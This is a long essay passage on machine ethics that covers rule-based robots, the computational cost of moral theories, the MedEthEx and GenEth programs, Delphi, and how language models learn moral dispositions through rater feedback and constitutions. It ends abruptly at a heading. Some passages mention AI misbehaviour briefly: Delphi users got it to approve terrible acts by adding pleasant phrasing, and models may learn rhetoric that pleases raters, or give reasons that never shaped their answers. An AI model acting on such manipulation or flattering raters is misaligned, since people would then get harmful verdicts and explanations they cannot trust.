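In a simpler design, people justify the rules and the machine applies them. Deontic logic is ordinary logic with extra symbols for "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden", and rules that connect them, such as that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed that people write an ethical code in this logic and that a robot take an action only if there is a proof that the code permits it.

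A code for the refusal case might contain three rules:

- A carer must not give a treatment that a competent patient has refused.
- A carer must explain again if the patient has not understood the consequences of refusing.
- A carer must not raise the matter again once the patient has made a fully autonomous decision.

The robot can prove that it must explain again to the woman who refuses dialysis if its description of her case states that she has not understood the consequences. For the religious man, it can prove that it must not explain again if the description states that his decision is fully autonomous. If the description leaves both matters open, the robot can prove neither conclusion and does nothing. Doing nothing can also be the wrong choice, and Tolmeijer and colleagues note more generally that a decision not to act has a moral dimension.

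This method is attractive because a proof covers every situation to which the rules apply, including those nobody thought to test. But the proof shows only that the robot follows those rules. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that the method assumes a correct and widely accepted specification already exists.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) gives two conditions for relying on a rule of the form "if X, do Y". The machine must be able to tell X from things that merely resemble it, and Y must be the right response to every X. If both conditions held, the machine could look up the right action almost instantly. In the example, the machine would need to recognise a patient who has not understood, which was already the hardest part of the woman's case.

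Conflicting duties are a particular problem for this design. In standard deontic logic, "the carer must try again" and "the carer must not try again" contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot with both rules could prove that every action is permitted. Programmers can write exceptions into the rules, but Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that this makes the rules extremely long.

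Another solution is to rank the principles. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that does this using a version of Ross's theory. Its programmers put abstract principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property" in a fixed order. Other components identify which principles each available action would violate, and the system chooses the least unethical action according to that order.

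If the order puts "respect an autonomous refusal" above "prevent avoidable harm", and that above "do not annoy the patient", the system will talk to the confused woman again and leave the religious man alone. Both verdicts are sensible. But Ross thought that no fixed order of duties was correct, so the programmers have made his theory computable by giving up one of its main claims. A ranking alone would let a trivial breach of autonomy outweigh a grave and certain harm.

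### What researchers had built by 2020

Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed the attempts to build such machines. They found 49 papers describing 48 machines that were explicitly sensitive to ethical considerations, and sorted them by the kind of theory involved. Their classification has 50 entries:

| Kind of theory | Entries |
|---|---|
| Deontological (rules or duties) | 15 |
| Consequentialist (outcomes) | 9 |
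| Particularist | 2 |
| Hybrid of several kinds | 12 |
| Configurable, with the choice left to the user | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 8 |

Deontological systems were the most common in the survey, and no system was based on virtue ethics alone. Most researchers worked top-down, and only about a tenth relied purely on learning. The survey describes the field before language models were widely used.

More than half of the machines had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few worked examples. Researchers evaluated about half of the rest with tests and the other half with formal proofs. Tolmeijer and colleagues list only six systems that researchers tested against expert judgement. Most researchers had therefore not tried the obvious test of whether a machine can apply an accepted theory to cases, and there were no shared sets of test cases.

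Nearly three quarters of the proposals were not designed for a particular field. That is surprising if machine ethics is supposed to link theory with practice, since applied ethicists work on the problems of particular fields. Tolmeijer and colleagues want future projects to combine ethical theory with the standards that experts in a field accept, which most projects in their survey did not do. About three quarters of the machines also needed a person to prepare the input.

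### Disagreement about which theory to use

Ethicists disagree about which moral theory is correct, so whichever one a programmer picks, many ethicists will think it is mistaken. Stenseke gives three replies to this objection in his thesis. Disagreement can be productive, because it forces people to justify and improve their views. People already make decisions despite it, so it isn't a reason to stop building machines either. And in most real situations the rival theories recommend the same thing.

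Stenseke's last reply is the strongest. Philosophers invented the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, to make the theories disagree. Many hospital decisions do not cause this disagreement. For example, a utilitarian, a Kantian and a clinician using the four principles would probably all talk again to the woman who has not understood her kidney failure.

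They might not agree about the religious man, though, and a machine on a hospital ward would also deal with patients like him. The comparison with human decisions is also limited, because a manufacturer who programs a disputed view into a machine affects the patients of every hospital that buys it, while a nurse who acts on such a view affects only her own.

Agreement between moral theories is also less useful to theorists than to manufacturers, because a verdict that every plausible theory supports is no evidence for the particular theory the machine uses.

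### Whether ethics has an algorithm

Moor asked in a 1995 paper whether ethics is computable. Moral philosophers have rarely tried to provide an algorithm, which is a procedure that a machine can carry out step by step without further judgement. Charisi and colleagues write that prescriptions of good behaviour suffice for people, but "for machines we need algorithms". They add that an algorithm must specify every situation in which it can make a decision.

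It is hard to imagine anyone writing an algorithm for morality in general. Stenseke's paper on complexity separates that task from narrower ones. Nobody knows how to state "Do what is moral" as a formal problem, but "Which of these actions will produce the greatest net pleasure, given these estimates?" is easy to state, and Jeremy solves it. The lack of an algorithm for the general problem is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build a machine that settles every dilemma, but not that a machine could apply a particular theory to a well-defined set of cases. A separate objection, that no set of principles can capture good moral judgement, would apply just as much to machines that learned their principles.

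Some critics think they can prove that the obstacle is permanent. In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) appeals to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop or run forever. Passamonti argues that explicit ethical machines that infer their principles from the bottom up therefore cannot reason morally, and that they cannot be moral agents.

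Turing's proof rules out a single method that works for all programs, but that alone does not support such a broad conclusion. It is often easy to show that a particular program stops. Jeremy always stops, because it multiplies and adds a finite list of numbers. Programmers can also set a time limit and have the machine call a nurse when time runs out. To rule out ethical machines in general, a critic would have to show that ordinary moral decisions require solving the halting problem. People make moral decisions without a general solution to it.

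### Too many plans to compare

Even when an algorithm exists, it may take too long to be useful. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. If the time grows exponentially, for example by doubling with each additional item, the problem is intractable, because a somewhat larger input can take any computer too long to solve.

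Stenseke applies this distinction to moral theories. He begins with a utilitarian machine that already knows how good the outcome of every plan would be. To find the best single action, it only has to check each action once. But actions can affect one another, as when a carer gives a patient a painkiller and also talks to her about treatment. The machine then has to compare combinations, of which there are 2ⁿ − 1 for n actions. The order can matter as well, since a painkiller given before the conversation may help the patient think clearly, while one given afterwards comes too late for that. The numbers grow as follows if the machine may take each action at most once:

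| Available actions | Single actions to check | Combinations | Combinations in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 30 | 30 | 1,073,741,823 | about 7 × 10³² |

A computer checking a billion plans a second would need more than a million times the age of the universe to check all the plans counted in the last figure.

In reality the outcomes would also be uncertain, and the situation would change while the machine was calculating. Stenseke gives the example of a kindergarten manager with more children than babysitters, who must decide which children to watch while the others get up to mischief unseen. No efficient method can guarantee even a close-to-best answer to this problem in its general form. He concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

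Rules need less computing. Stenseke reports a 2020 study by Felix Lindner and colleagues, who examined how hard it is to determine whether a plan is morally permissible. Under two deontological principles, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. Under utilitarianism, the problem is of a kind that computer scientists believe has no efficient solution, and checking a plan against principles about avoiding harm is also intractable. But Stenseke warns that a machine can apply rules quickly only because people have already worked out which actions are right in which situations.

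These results are less damaging than they first appear. Stenseke says that intractability hardly matters when there are few options, and the carer in the refusal case has only two. Miles Brundage had discussed computational limits on moral machines more informally in 2014. Tolmeijer and colleagues think that limiting a machine to one field reduces problems of this kind. Programmers can also settle for a plan that is good enough, but they then have to decide how good that must be. For example, an efficient method may guarantee a plan at least half as good as the best one, but a theory that requires people to maximise happiness doesn't specify whether half is acceptable.

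The results probably apply to people too. Nobody compares a billion plans before helping a patient, so if intractability showed that machines cannot be moral, it would show the same about human beings. In his thesis, Stenseke therefore proposes that a theory should guide an agent's actions only if the agent has the resources to solve the problems the theory poses, since otherwise the theory requires the impossible.

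Many utilitarians would answer that their theory defines which action is right, and that people should use simpler rules to decide what to do. For them, the proposal limits those rules but doesn't affect the theory. But it challenges anyone who offers act utilitarianism as a decision method, because of the moral principle that nobody can be obliged to do what they cannot do. This is one of the better examples of programming leading to an argument in ethics. Philosophers already knew that utilitarian calculation was difficult, but complexity theory can show how difficult it is and which features of a problem make it so.

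### Character instead of rules

Virtue ethicists might object to all these designs, because a good carer is honest, patient and kind and does not consult a formula. The Andersons set virtue ethics aside because, they say, people care only about what machines do. Others doubt that a machine can have a character. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that nobody can tell from a few actions whether an agent has a virtue, since that depends on the agent's reasons. A machine could copy a virtuous person, but someone would have to choose which person it copies.

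Stenseke thinks virtue ethics is still useful, because Aristotle held that people acquire practical wisdom through experience. Stenseke thinks this makes it suit machines that learn, just as deontology suits machines that follow rules and utilitarianism suits machines that predict outcomes. He has designed artificial virtuous agents that use machine learning, and tested the idea in a simulation of the tragedy of the commons, where individuals who each take too much of a shared resource ruin it for everyone. Success in the simulation does not show that such an agent would treat a frightened patient well, because a hospital is much more complex than a simulated game.

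He illustrates the main danger with a story about a robot called AristoMatic, which tries to learn courage but imitates thrill-seekers. It later rushes into a burning building without the proper equipment and gets in the firefighters' way. A care robot might similarly mistake stubbornness for dedication if it learned from nurses who never accepted a refusal. To correct it, someone would have to know which nurses were good examples, and it would be hard to explain that choice without saying something about what patients are owed. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, the philosopher Joram Graf Haber even claims that every virtue has a principle that expresses it, and every principle a virtue.

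### Machines with several theories

If each theory works well in some situations and badly in others, an obvious response is to give the machine more than one theory. The two other robots in Stenseke's story both have this problem. KantBot acts quickly in an emergency but ruins surprise parties because it refuses to lie. Benthamizer allocates the town's resources fairly but is still calculating while a building burns. Stenseke argues that a capable machine should follow rules when it has no time to work out the consequences, consider consequences when the rules give no clear guidance, and learn from experience when circumstances keep changing.

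About half of the hybrid systems that Tolmeijer and colleagues found give one theory priority. Usually the machine follows rules and considers consequences when the rules conflict or give no answer. In the refusal case, such a machine could follow a rule against pressing a patient whose decision is fully autonomous, and use the Andersons' formula for patients whose decisions are only partly autonomous. That would prevent the formula from sending the carer back to the religious man repeatedly. But someone still has to decide where full autonomy begins, and the rule would not protect a patient just short of that point. When neither theory has priority, the programmers need a way to combine conflicting verdicts.

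Rautenbach and Keet leave the choice of theory to the people the machine serves, because they think a machine with a single theory will keep offending people who hold a different one. They designed a common format for describing moral theories and used it for Kantianism, utilitarianism, egoism and divine command theory, which holds that right actions are those God wills. A suitably designed machine could then switch from one theory to another.

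Rautenbach and Keet show how four moral theories handle a version of the trolley problem in which a railway company's control system can divert a train from five people towards one worker. Utilitarianism favours diverting it because fewer people will die. Egoism, applied to the company, also favours diverting it because five deaths would make worse headlines than one. On their reading, Kantianism forbids diverting the train because that uses the worker as a mere means, and divine command theory forbids it because it directly kills him. Many Kantians would dispute that the worker is used as a means, since his death does nothing to help save the five. Even a short entry for a theory in a common format therefore depends on someone's interpretation of that theory.

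Letting people choose how a machine decides is reasonable when the decision concerns only themselves. A patient might tell a care robot in advance how hard it should try to persuade her if she refuses treatment. Letting the railway company choose egoism is much less reasonable when the worker on the track has no say. The Andersons complained that Ross's reliance on intuition lets people treat whichever duty is convenient as the most important. A machine that offers a choice of theories would likewise let its owner pick whichever theory is convenient.

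The format may be more useful to ethicists than to owners. An ethicist could describe a patient once and run the description through each theory. She would see where the verdicts differ and which premise causes the difference, but she would still have to decide which verdict was right.

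## Learning principles from cases that ethicists have judged

The Andersons also worked in the opposite direction, from verdicts to a principle. In the mid-2000s, they and the computer scientist Chris Armen built MedEthEx, a program that took patient cases on which ethicists already agreed and searched for a rule that gave the agreed verdicts. Researchers who want moral judgements from a machine today usually start with a language model, but MedEthEx is still the main evidence that building ethical machines can add something to moral theory. It is also small enough to check by hand.

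### Three duties and eighteen kinds of patient

MedEthEx deals only with the refusal case. Anderson and colleagues took three of Beauchamp and Childress's principles as duties and scored each of the carer's two options on all three. The scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction:

- Nonmaleficence: −2 if the option will probably lead to severe harm that the carer could have prevented, +2 if it will probably prevent such harm.
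- Beneficence: −2 if the other option would probably have improved the patient's life significantly, +2 if this one will.
- Respect for autonomy: +2 for accepting a refusal that the carer believes is fully autonomous, +1 for accepting one that she believes is not, and −1 for trying again.

The harm at stake can be none, some or severe, the benefit can be none, some or great, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 kinds of patient. Anderson and colleagues gave the program the right answer for four of them. They took these answers from work by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from Susan Anderson's judgement, which they considered typical of the field. The table gives the scores in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

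| Patient | Try again | Accept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| Refuses medicine that would ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| Has incurable cancer but has convinced himself that he is free of it, and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
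| Refuses safe surgery on a large facial growth, probably because he is depressed | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

A good deal of ethical judgment goes into these numbers before any learning starts. The cancer patient will die some months earlier without chemotherapy, and Anderson and colleagues count that as some harm rather than severe harm. They also score trying again to persuade a patient as if it were sure to work, giving it full credit for the harm that treatment would prevent. The religious man probably won't change his mind, but trying again still scores +2 for nonmaleficence in his case.

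### How the program finds a rule

Inductive logic programming is a kind of machine learning that produces logical conditions people can read. The user supplies positive examples, where a relation holds, and negative examples, where it does not, and the program searches for conditions that fit all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. In MedEthEx the relation is "is ethically preferable to". Each verdict gives one example of each kind, because if accepting a refusal is preferable to trying again, then trying again is not preferable to accepting it. Four verdicts give eight examples. The program starts with the hypothesis that every option is preferable to every other, then adds conditions until it has excluded the four negative examples.

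The conditions concern differences between scores. For the religious man, accepting minus trying again gives −4 for nonmaleficence (N), −4 for beneficence (B) and +3 for autonomy (A). According to the learned rule, one option is preferable to another if the differences meet at least one of these conditions:

1. A is at least 3.
2. N is at least −1, B is at least −3 and A is at least −1.
3. N is at least 1 and A is at least −2.
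4. B is at least 3 and A is at least −2.

For the 18 kinds of patient, this amounts to a rule that Anderson and colleagues put into English. A carer should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. Otherwise she should accept it.

MedEthEx asks questions about the patient and converts the answers into numbers, so the user does not have to know about the scores. For the woman with failing kidneys who does not believe she needs dialysis, accepting her decision would score −2, −2, +1, and trying again to change her mind would score +2, +2, −1. Subtracting the first set of scores from the second gives +4, +4, −2, which meets the third and fourth conditions. Subtracting the other way meets none of the conditions, so the doctor should talk to her again.

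If she refuses a second time for the same reason, the scores are the same and the program will give the same advice. The rule doesn't limit the number of attempts or account for the growing distress of a patient whose doctor keeps coming back. The rule is also very sensitive to the line between full and partial autonomy. Under it, a fully autonomous patient may refuse a drug that would save his life, but a doctor should try again to persuade a patient who falls slightly short of full autonomy, even if only minor harm is at stake.

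A simpler program would have given each duty a weight and added up the weighted scores. Anderson and colleagues thought that weights could not express how the duties are related, and their training cases confirm this. Let n, b and a be the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Accepting the religious man's refusal is right only if 3a is greater than 4n + 4b. Trying again with the cancer patient is right only if 2n + 2b is greater than 2a, or equivalently, if 4n + 4b is greater than 4a. Both can be true only if 3a is greater than 4a, which is impossible when a is positive.

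This result depends on the scale, however. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2, weights of 1.1, 0.9 and 1 would give the right verdict for all 18 kinds of patient. The ethicists treat a fully autonomous refusal as decisive, but the original scale makes it worth only one point more than a doubtful refusal.

### How much the four verdicts settled

According to the Andersons, the rule also gives the correct answer for the 14 kinds of patient that the program had not seen. This is limited evidence of generalisation, because most of those answers follow from the training cases and the common-sense principle that if trying again is right at some level of harm and benefit, it is also right when more is at stake and the refusal is equally autonomous.

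The verdict on the religious man then settles all the other fully autonomous refusals, eight of the 14 cases, because he has the most to lose and the carer should still accept his decision. The verdict on the patient who believed the rumours settles the case where nothing is at stake. The verdict on the cancer patient settles three more, in which the patient risks more harm than he does, stands to lose more benefit, or both. In the two remaining cases, the refusal is not fully autonomous and the patient risks either some harm or severe harm, but would lose no other benefit. An example might be someone terrified of needles who refuses an injection against a mild infection.

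The most interesting part of the rule depends on these two. Under the rule, some harm is enough to justify another attempt, but some loss of benefit is not. Anderson and colleagues point out that this supports Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to do good. But the training cases fit a different rule equally well. It assigns one point each for some harm and some loss of benefit, and two each for severe harm and great loss of benefit. A partly autonomous patient gets another attempt if the total is at least two. This rule treats harm and benefit alike, and it differs from the learned one only for patients who risk some harm and no loss of benefit.

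MedEthEx produced the rule that favours Ross because, as Anderson and colleagues explain, their implementation tends to put conditions on as few duties as possible. The support for Ross therefore comes from the ethicists' view of that one remaining kind of patient, and the program contributed a guess that matched it.

The four conditions also cover situations that cannot arise in the refusal case, and some of the results there are absurd. For example, an option that is one point worse than its rival on all three duties meets the second condition, so each option counts as preferable to the other. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition is "somewhat speculative", and they would revise it if they found a contrary case. No such case can arise among the 18 kinds of patient, because the difference in autonomy is always two or three points. Anyone applying the conditions to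 another dilemma would need to check them again.

### GenEth and decisions in other fields

The Andersons did use their rule elsewhere, in EthEl, a system for the care of elderly people that reminds patients to take their medicine and decides when to report a refusal to a supervisor. In their account, notifying the supervisor takes the place of trying again. This substitution is questionable, since a patient may mind a report to her doctor much more than another reminder.

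Anderson and Anderson's next program, GenEth, infers duties from cases instead of starting with fixed ones. They describe it as a "general ethical dilemma analyzer" that produces principles through a dialogue with ethicists. An ethicist enters a dilemma with two options, describes a case by its morally relevant features, and states which option is right. The program infers a duty to maximise a feature if it is present in the right option, and to minimise it if it is present in the wrong one. When two cases have the same description but different verdicts, the ethicist has to add a feature or use a finer scale. GenEth uses the same learning method as MedEthEx.

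Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, explain how a machine would use such a principle. At each moment, the machine scores all its possible actions, uses the learned principle to sort them from best to worst, and takes one of the best. It can justify the choice by citing the condition the action met and the cases that condition came from. Anderson and Anderson call this case-supported principle-based behaviour. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, applied this approach to a simulated robot and a real one.

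Anderson and Anderson's main example is a car that can take control from its driver. The car's duties are to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. In one of the six training cases, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the car should not intervene. In another, the driver is far above the speed limit for no apparent reason, and the car should take control.

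GenEth learned a rule from these cases with five conditions, any one of which is enough to make an option preferable. One is met whenever an option does better at staying in lane, and another whenever it does better at preventing imminent harm. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child. Taking control from her would meet the lane condition, but the car would hit the child. Leaving her in control would save the child and so meet the harm condition. Read literally, the rule makes each option preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson reasonably say that a rule from so few cases is incomplete and that further cases would refine it, but someone has to think of a case like this one before the program can learn from it.

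They also tested four of GenEth's principles against ethicists' judgments. They call this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge whether a machine is intelligent by its answers. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients to take medicine, the refusal case, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as the system 123 times out of 140, or about 88%. On every question, most of them agreed with it.

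One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%. About 60% of the questions were cases the system had learned from, so they test whether other ethicists share the project's verdicts more than whether the rules work on new cases. The sample was also small. Even so, this was a better test than most machines of the period received, and it gives some support to the idea that a program can apply agreed principles to cases.

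The ethicists disagreed most about the refusal case. The Andersons had chosen it for MedEthEx because they thought the right answers were clear, and in 2021 Susan Anderson still described it as a dilemma "where the ethics is clear" (Anderson and colleagues). Anderson and Anderson think this disagreement matters less than disagreement in the other three fields, since nobody is likely to let a machine decide treatment on its own. That may be true, but the verdicts behind MedEthEx's rule still had less support than the word "consensus" implies.

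### Programs that only find similar cases

Bruce McLaren, a computer scientist, built two programs that follow casuistry more closely. Truth-Teller compares two cases in which someone must decide whether to tell the truth. It lists the reasons that apply to both cases, those that apply more strongly in one, and those that apply in only one. Suppose a doctor could hide a bad diagnosis from either of two patients, one who has asked to hear it and one who has asked not to. An analysis like Truth-Teller's would identify the patients' wishes as the relevant difference and leave the user to decide how much it matters.

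McLaren's other program, SIROCCO, works with professional engineering ethics. A user describes a new dilemma in a formal language, and the program searches a database for similar earlier cases and the principles used to resolve them. This approach suits professional codes because a rule such as "protect the public" means little until people know how earlier boards applied it, and SIROCCO attaches such cases to its principles.

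SIROCCO was good at finding relevant cases but did worse than an ethics review board given the same task. McLaren designed it not to reach verdicts because he thought ethical problems are too ill-defined for that. The Andersons objected that problems which are ill-defined in general may be well defined in a narrow field, and that a decision consistent with earlier ones would still be useful to someone who wants advice. A program like SIROCCO can help an engineer who has forgotten an important precedent, but it doesn't advance moral theory, because it neither states new principles nor tests old ones.

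### Particularism and Guarini's network

These programs offer a way to examine Dancy's particularism. If he is right that a feature can count differently in different cases, the rules a program learns should eventually fail to fit some verdicts.

MedEthEx never found a duty that reversed direction between cases, but it could hardly have done so. The program gives each duty a fixed direction, and its rule consists only of minimum differences between options on each duty, so preventing more harm can never count against an option. If the ethicists' verdicts had included a case where it did, the program would have found no rule. Four well-understood cases were very unlikely to include one. The success of MedEthEx suggests that principles work in one narrow dilemma, which many particularists could accept.

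The speeding driver is a better test. A generalist (someone who thinks moral judgement depends on principles) would say that speeding counts against what she does, even on the way to hospital, but that the passenger's need outweighs it. GenEth represents the case this way. A particularist could say that speeding counts in favour of what she does on this occasion, since the whole point is to arrive quickly. Both accounts give the same verdict, so we cannot tell from the case alone which is right.

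Generalists can deal with almost any apparent reversal in a similar way. In Dancy's example of the athlete's pain, an ethicist using GenEth could replace "pain" with "pain that the person has not chosen". DeGrazia and Millum would approve if the revised feature also worked in other cases. Particularists reply that these repairs will never end. Michael Anderson says in Anderson and colleagues that the number of morally relevant features is probably finite. His claim is partly testable, because if it is right, ethicists should need to add new features less often as they enter more cases. Six cases about driving are far too few to test this.

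In *Moral Artifacts*, a student paper from 2018–19, Jun Kyung You complains that researchers in the field take the generalist view for granted and argues that a particularist design might suit machines better. The philosopher Marcello Guarini had tried something close to this in 2006, when he trained a simple neural network on cases of killing and allowing to die. He described each case by its motives and consequences and labelled it acceptable or unacceptable. The network then classified many new cases plausibly, although nobody had given it a principle.

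Particularists can take some encouragement from this, because it shows that a machine can sort cases without written rules. But such a machine may still behave as if it followed rules, because its network's connections turn each description into a verdict in a fixed way, and someone might be able to state that pattern in words.

Guarini concluded that the network could not fully account for moral reasoning. A moral agent must be able to question what it has learned, and a designer who leaves this ability out is assuming that the training cases were all judged correctly. People often revise their judgements by asking what distinguishes two similar cases. Someone who approves of killing in self-defence and condemns killing for revenge may say that only the first is necessary to prevent a death. She has then stated a rule that she can use to re-examine other cases, including some she thought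 she had settled.

Guarini wrote that at least some human reflection seems to require explicit rules, which allows that people might revise some judgments without them. A casuist might change her mind about one patient by comparing him with another. But unless she had some view about why the comparison mattered, she could not easily check whether the change should affect a third patient. This is a strong reason to want principles in a machine that has to correct itself, even if Dancy is right that no list of them is complete.

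### Delphi and the opinions of many people

All these programs learned from a small number of experts. Other researchers wanted programs to learn from the public. In 2005 Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki suggested that household robots should search the web for opinions about what is normal or harmful and follow the majority because, they argued, most people behave ethically without studying ethics. Web searches at that time were a crude way to find the majority opinion. A much larger experiment followed in 2021, when Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations.

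A user typed in an action and Delphi returned a short verdict, such as that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is not. In the first version of the study, human evaluators accepted about 92% of its answers to new examples. But users found that adding a pleasant phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy" could make it rate terrible acts as acceptable. Jiang and colleagues' journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), describes the system as predicting the moral judgements of people in the United States, and acknowledges that it has limited awareness of other cultures and reproduces common biases.

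In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that the project combines many people's judgements into something like an average opinion, which is no guide to what is right. Jiang and colleagues can answer that they only meant to describe what people think. But when a system answers "it's wrong" to a question about what to do, the answer will look like advice to most users.

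Averaging has a further problem, which remains even if every person consulted is sensible. Suppose three people all accept that a carer should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and serious harm is likely, and that otherwise she should not. They disagree about one patient:

| | Not fully autonomous? | Serious harm likely? | Try again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
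| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

For each condition, a majority believes that it holds. A majority also believes that the carer should not try again, although all three people accept a rule that makes this combination impossible. A model trained on such answers could learn an inconsistent set of opinions even though each person's opinions are consistent.

Susan Anderson thinks that applied ethicists should normally supply the cases, because they have expertise that other people lack. Michael Anderson doubts that anyone could guarantee ethical behaviour from systems that learn from unvetted data in a way nobody can inspect. The Andersons' method avoids both problems, but it works only for the few dilemmas that ethicists have already described and settled, whereas Delphi would answer almost any question.

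Jiang and colleagues, like the Andersons, nevertheless trace their method to a 1951 article by Rawls about finding principles that explain the judgements of competent people. The Andersons follow the article more closely at the start, since Rawls wanted only considered judgements and a quick reply to a survey may not be one. Jiang and colleagues' later version also tries combining learned judgements with explicit principles, which suggests that they too came to think that judgements alone are not enough.

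### Whether a learned rule is a discovery

The Andersons call MedEthEx's rule a discovery, although they admit it was already implicit in the ethicists' verdicts. A sceptic would say the program only summarised what its builders put in.

A summary can be a discovery, as Johannes Kepler's laws were. They summarised records of where the planets had been, and they were among the most important discoveries in astronomy. They fitted a huge number of observations that nobody had been able to reduce to a simple pattern, and they predicted positions that astronomers had not yet observed. MedEthEx's rule, by contrast, covers 18 kinds of patient, and common sense is enough to extend the four training verdicts to all but two of the rest. A philosopher could have found the rule by hand in an afternoon. The Andersons deserve credit mainly for describing the cases precisely enough to make the pattern visible,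 and they did most of that work before the learning began.

The rule also doesn't explain the pattern it describes. A theorist would want to know why minor harm justifies another conversation when a minor loss of benefit does not. Ross's distinction between harming and failing to help might explain this. However, a doctor who accepts a refusal is failing to prevent harm, not harming the patient in the ordinary sense, and Anderson and colleagues count this failure as a violation of nonmaleficence. Someone who thinks that preventing harm belongs under beneficence would describe the same patients differently and might learn a different rule. Ethicists would have to settle that disagreement by argument, since more verdicts about whether to try again would not show which description was better.

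The Andersons' finding is best described as a new and plausible generalisation about how some bioethicists judge one dilemma. It contributes to applied ethics, since a nurse could already use the rule, but it contributes much less to moral theory. The Andersons modelled their method on reflective equilibrium, but Anderson and colleagues' account of MedEthEx doesn't describe any ethicist changing her mind about a patient because of the rule. On 11 of the 28 questions in the 2015 test, at least one ethicist disagreed with the system. The Andersons could have looked for such changes of mind by showing the dissenters the relevant rule and asking them to reconsider, but they instead proposed to improve the result by rewording the questions.

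## Language models: noticing what matters and giving reasons

MedEthEx could weigh a patient's autonomy against the harm she faced, but only after someone had talked to her, worked out what mattered and answered the program's questions. Most machines of its kind needed similar help. In 2007, Moor called computers' lack of common-sense knowledge "probably the most serious objection" to building ethical machines, because ethical decisions often depend on such knowledge. He thought explicit ethical agents without common sense might still do well enough in a few situations, such as sending help to the right places after a hurricane.

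Moor raised a similar worry about empathy. People understand one another's needs partly through their own emotions, so a machine without emotions might overlook those needs. He suggested giving the machine a theory of human needs, including the behaviour that reveals them. A care robot with such a theory might take a patient's long silence as a sign of fear. Nobody has written a complete theory, but language models now learn much of the same knowledge from text.

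Moor also proposed that researchers could evaluate an ethical machine by comparing its decisions with human judgements about what it should do, or by asking it to justify its decisions and assessing its justifications. He preferred the second method because people can reasonably disagree about a verdict. If a machine's justifications were at least as persuasive as those of good human decision makers, he thought researchers could conclude that it was competent in that field. They would still have to ask whether anyone should use it. For example, a robot might be competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she might rightly want to choose for herself.

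Researchers have since tested language models in both of these ways, and some have also asked whether the stated reasons produced the verdict, a question Moor did not raise. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, it could agree with every nurse on a ward about which refusals to accept but give poor reasons, or give excellent reasons that had no influence on its answer.

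### How language models acquire moral dispositions

A language model first learns to predict text that includes novels, advice columns, medical guides and moral philosophy. It can better predict how a story about a woman refusing dialysis will continue if it has learned that people with failing kidneys die without treatment and that frightened people sometimes deny being ill. This training therefore supplies much of the common-sense knowledge that Moor found missing.

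In the next step, people compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. A separate program learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the model to produce responses that this program scores highly. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, trace the method to Paul Christiano and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that such comparisons could replace rewards that programmers specified by hand. From these choices, the model learns what people like to read, which may differ from what is right. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, suspect that raters favor responses that mention human rights and universal principles, and that models therefore learn to use this language whenever they are given a dilemma.

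Some developers also use written principles. The AI company Anthropic published a set for its Claude models in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026 with *Claude's Constitution* (2026). *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the new version relies less on rigid rules and more on reasoning from principles, though it keeps some absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude uses the document to write training material, including conversations where the constitution is relevant and responses that fit its values, and to rank possible responses. Anthropic can then train future versions on this material. Anthropic believes that explaining the reasons behind its principles makes good values more likely to develop, but acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always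 live up to them.

A constitution resembles top-down design in that people write the principles before the machine makes any decisions, but nobody has to turn those principles into an exact procedure. A company can write "respect people's choices" and leave the model to interpret the phrase. The Andersons expected the need for exactness to expose gaps in ethical theory, and leaving interpretation to the model removes most of that pressure. Developers may still notice that two principles conflict when they read a response they dislike, and they can then revise the wording. That would be a kind of reflective equilibrium, but a vague principle can remain unchanged for a long time if the model usually interprets it sensibly.

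### Moral Turing tests

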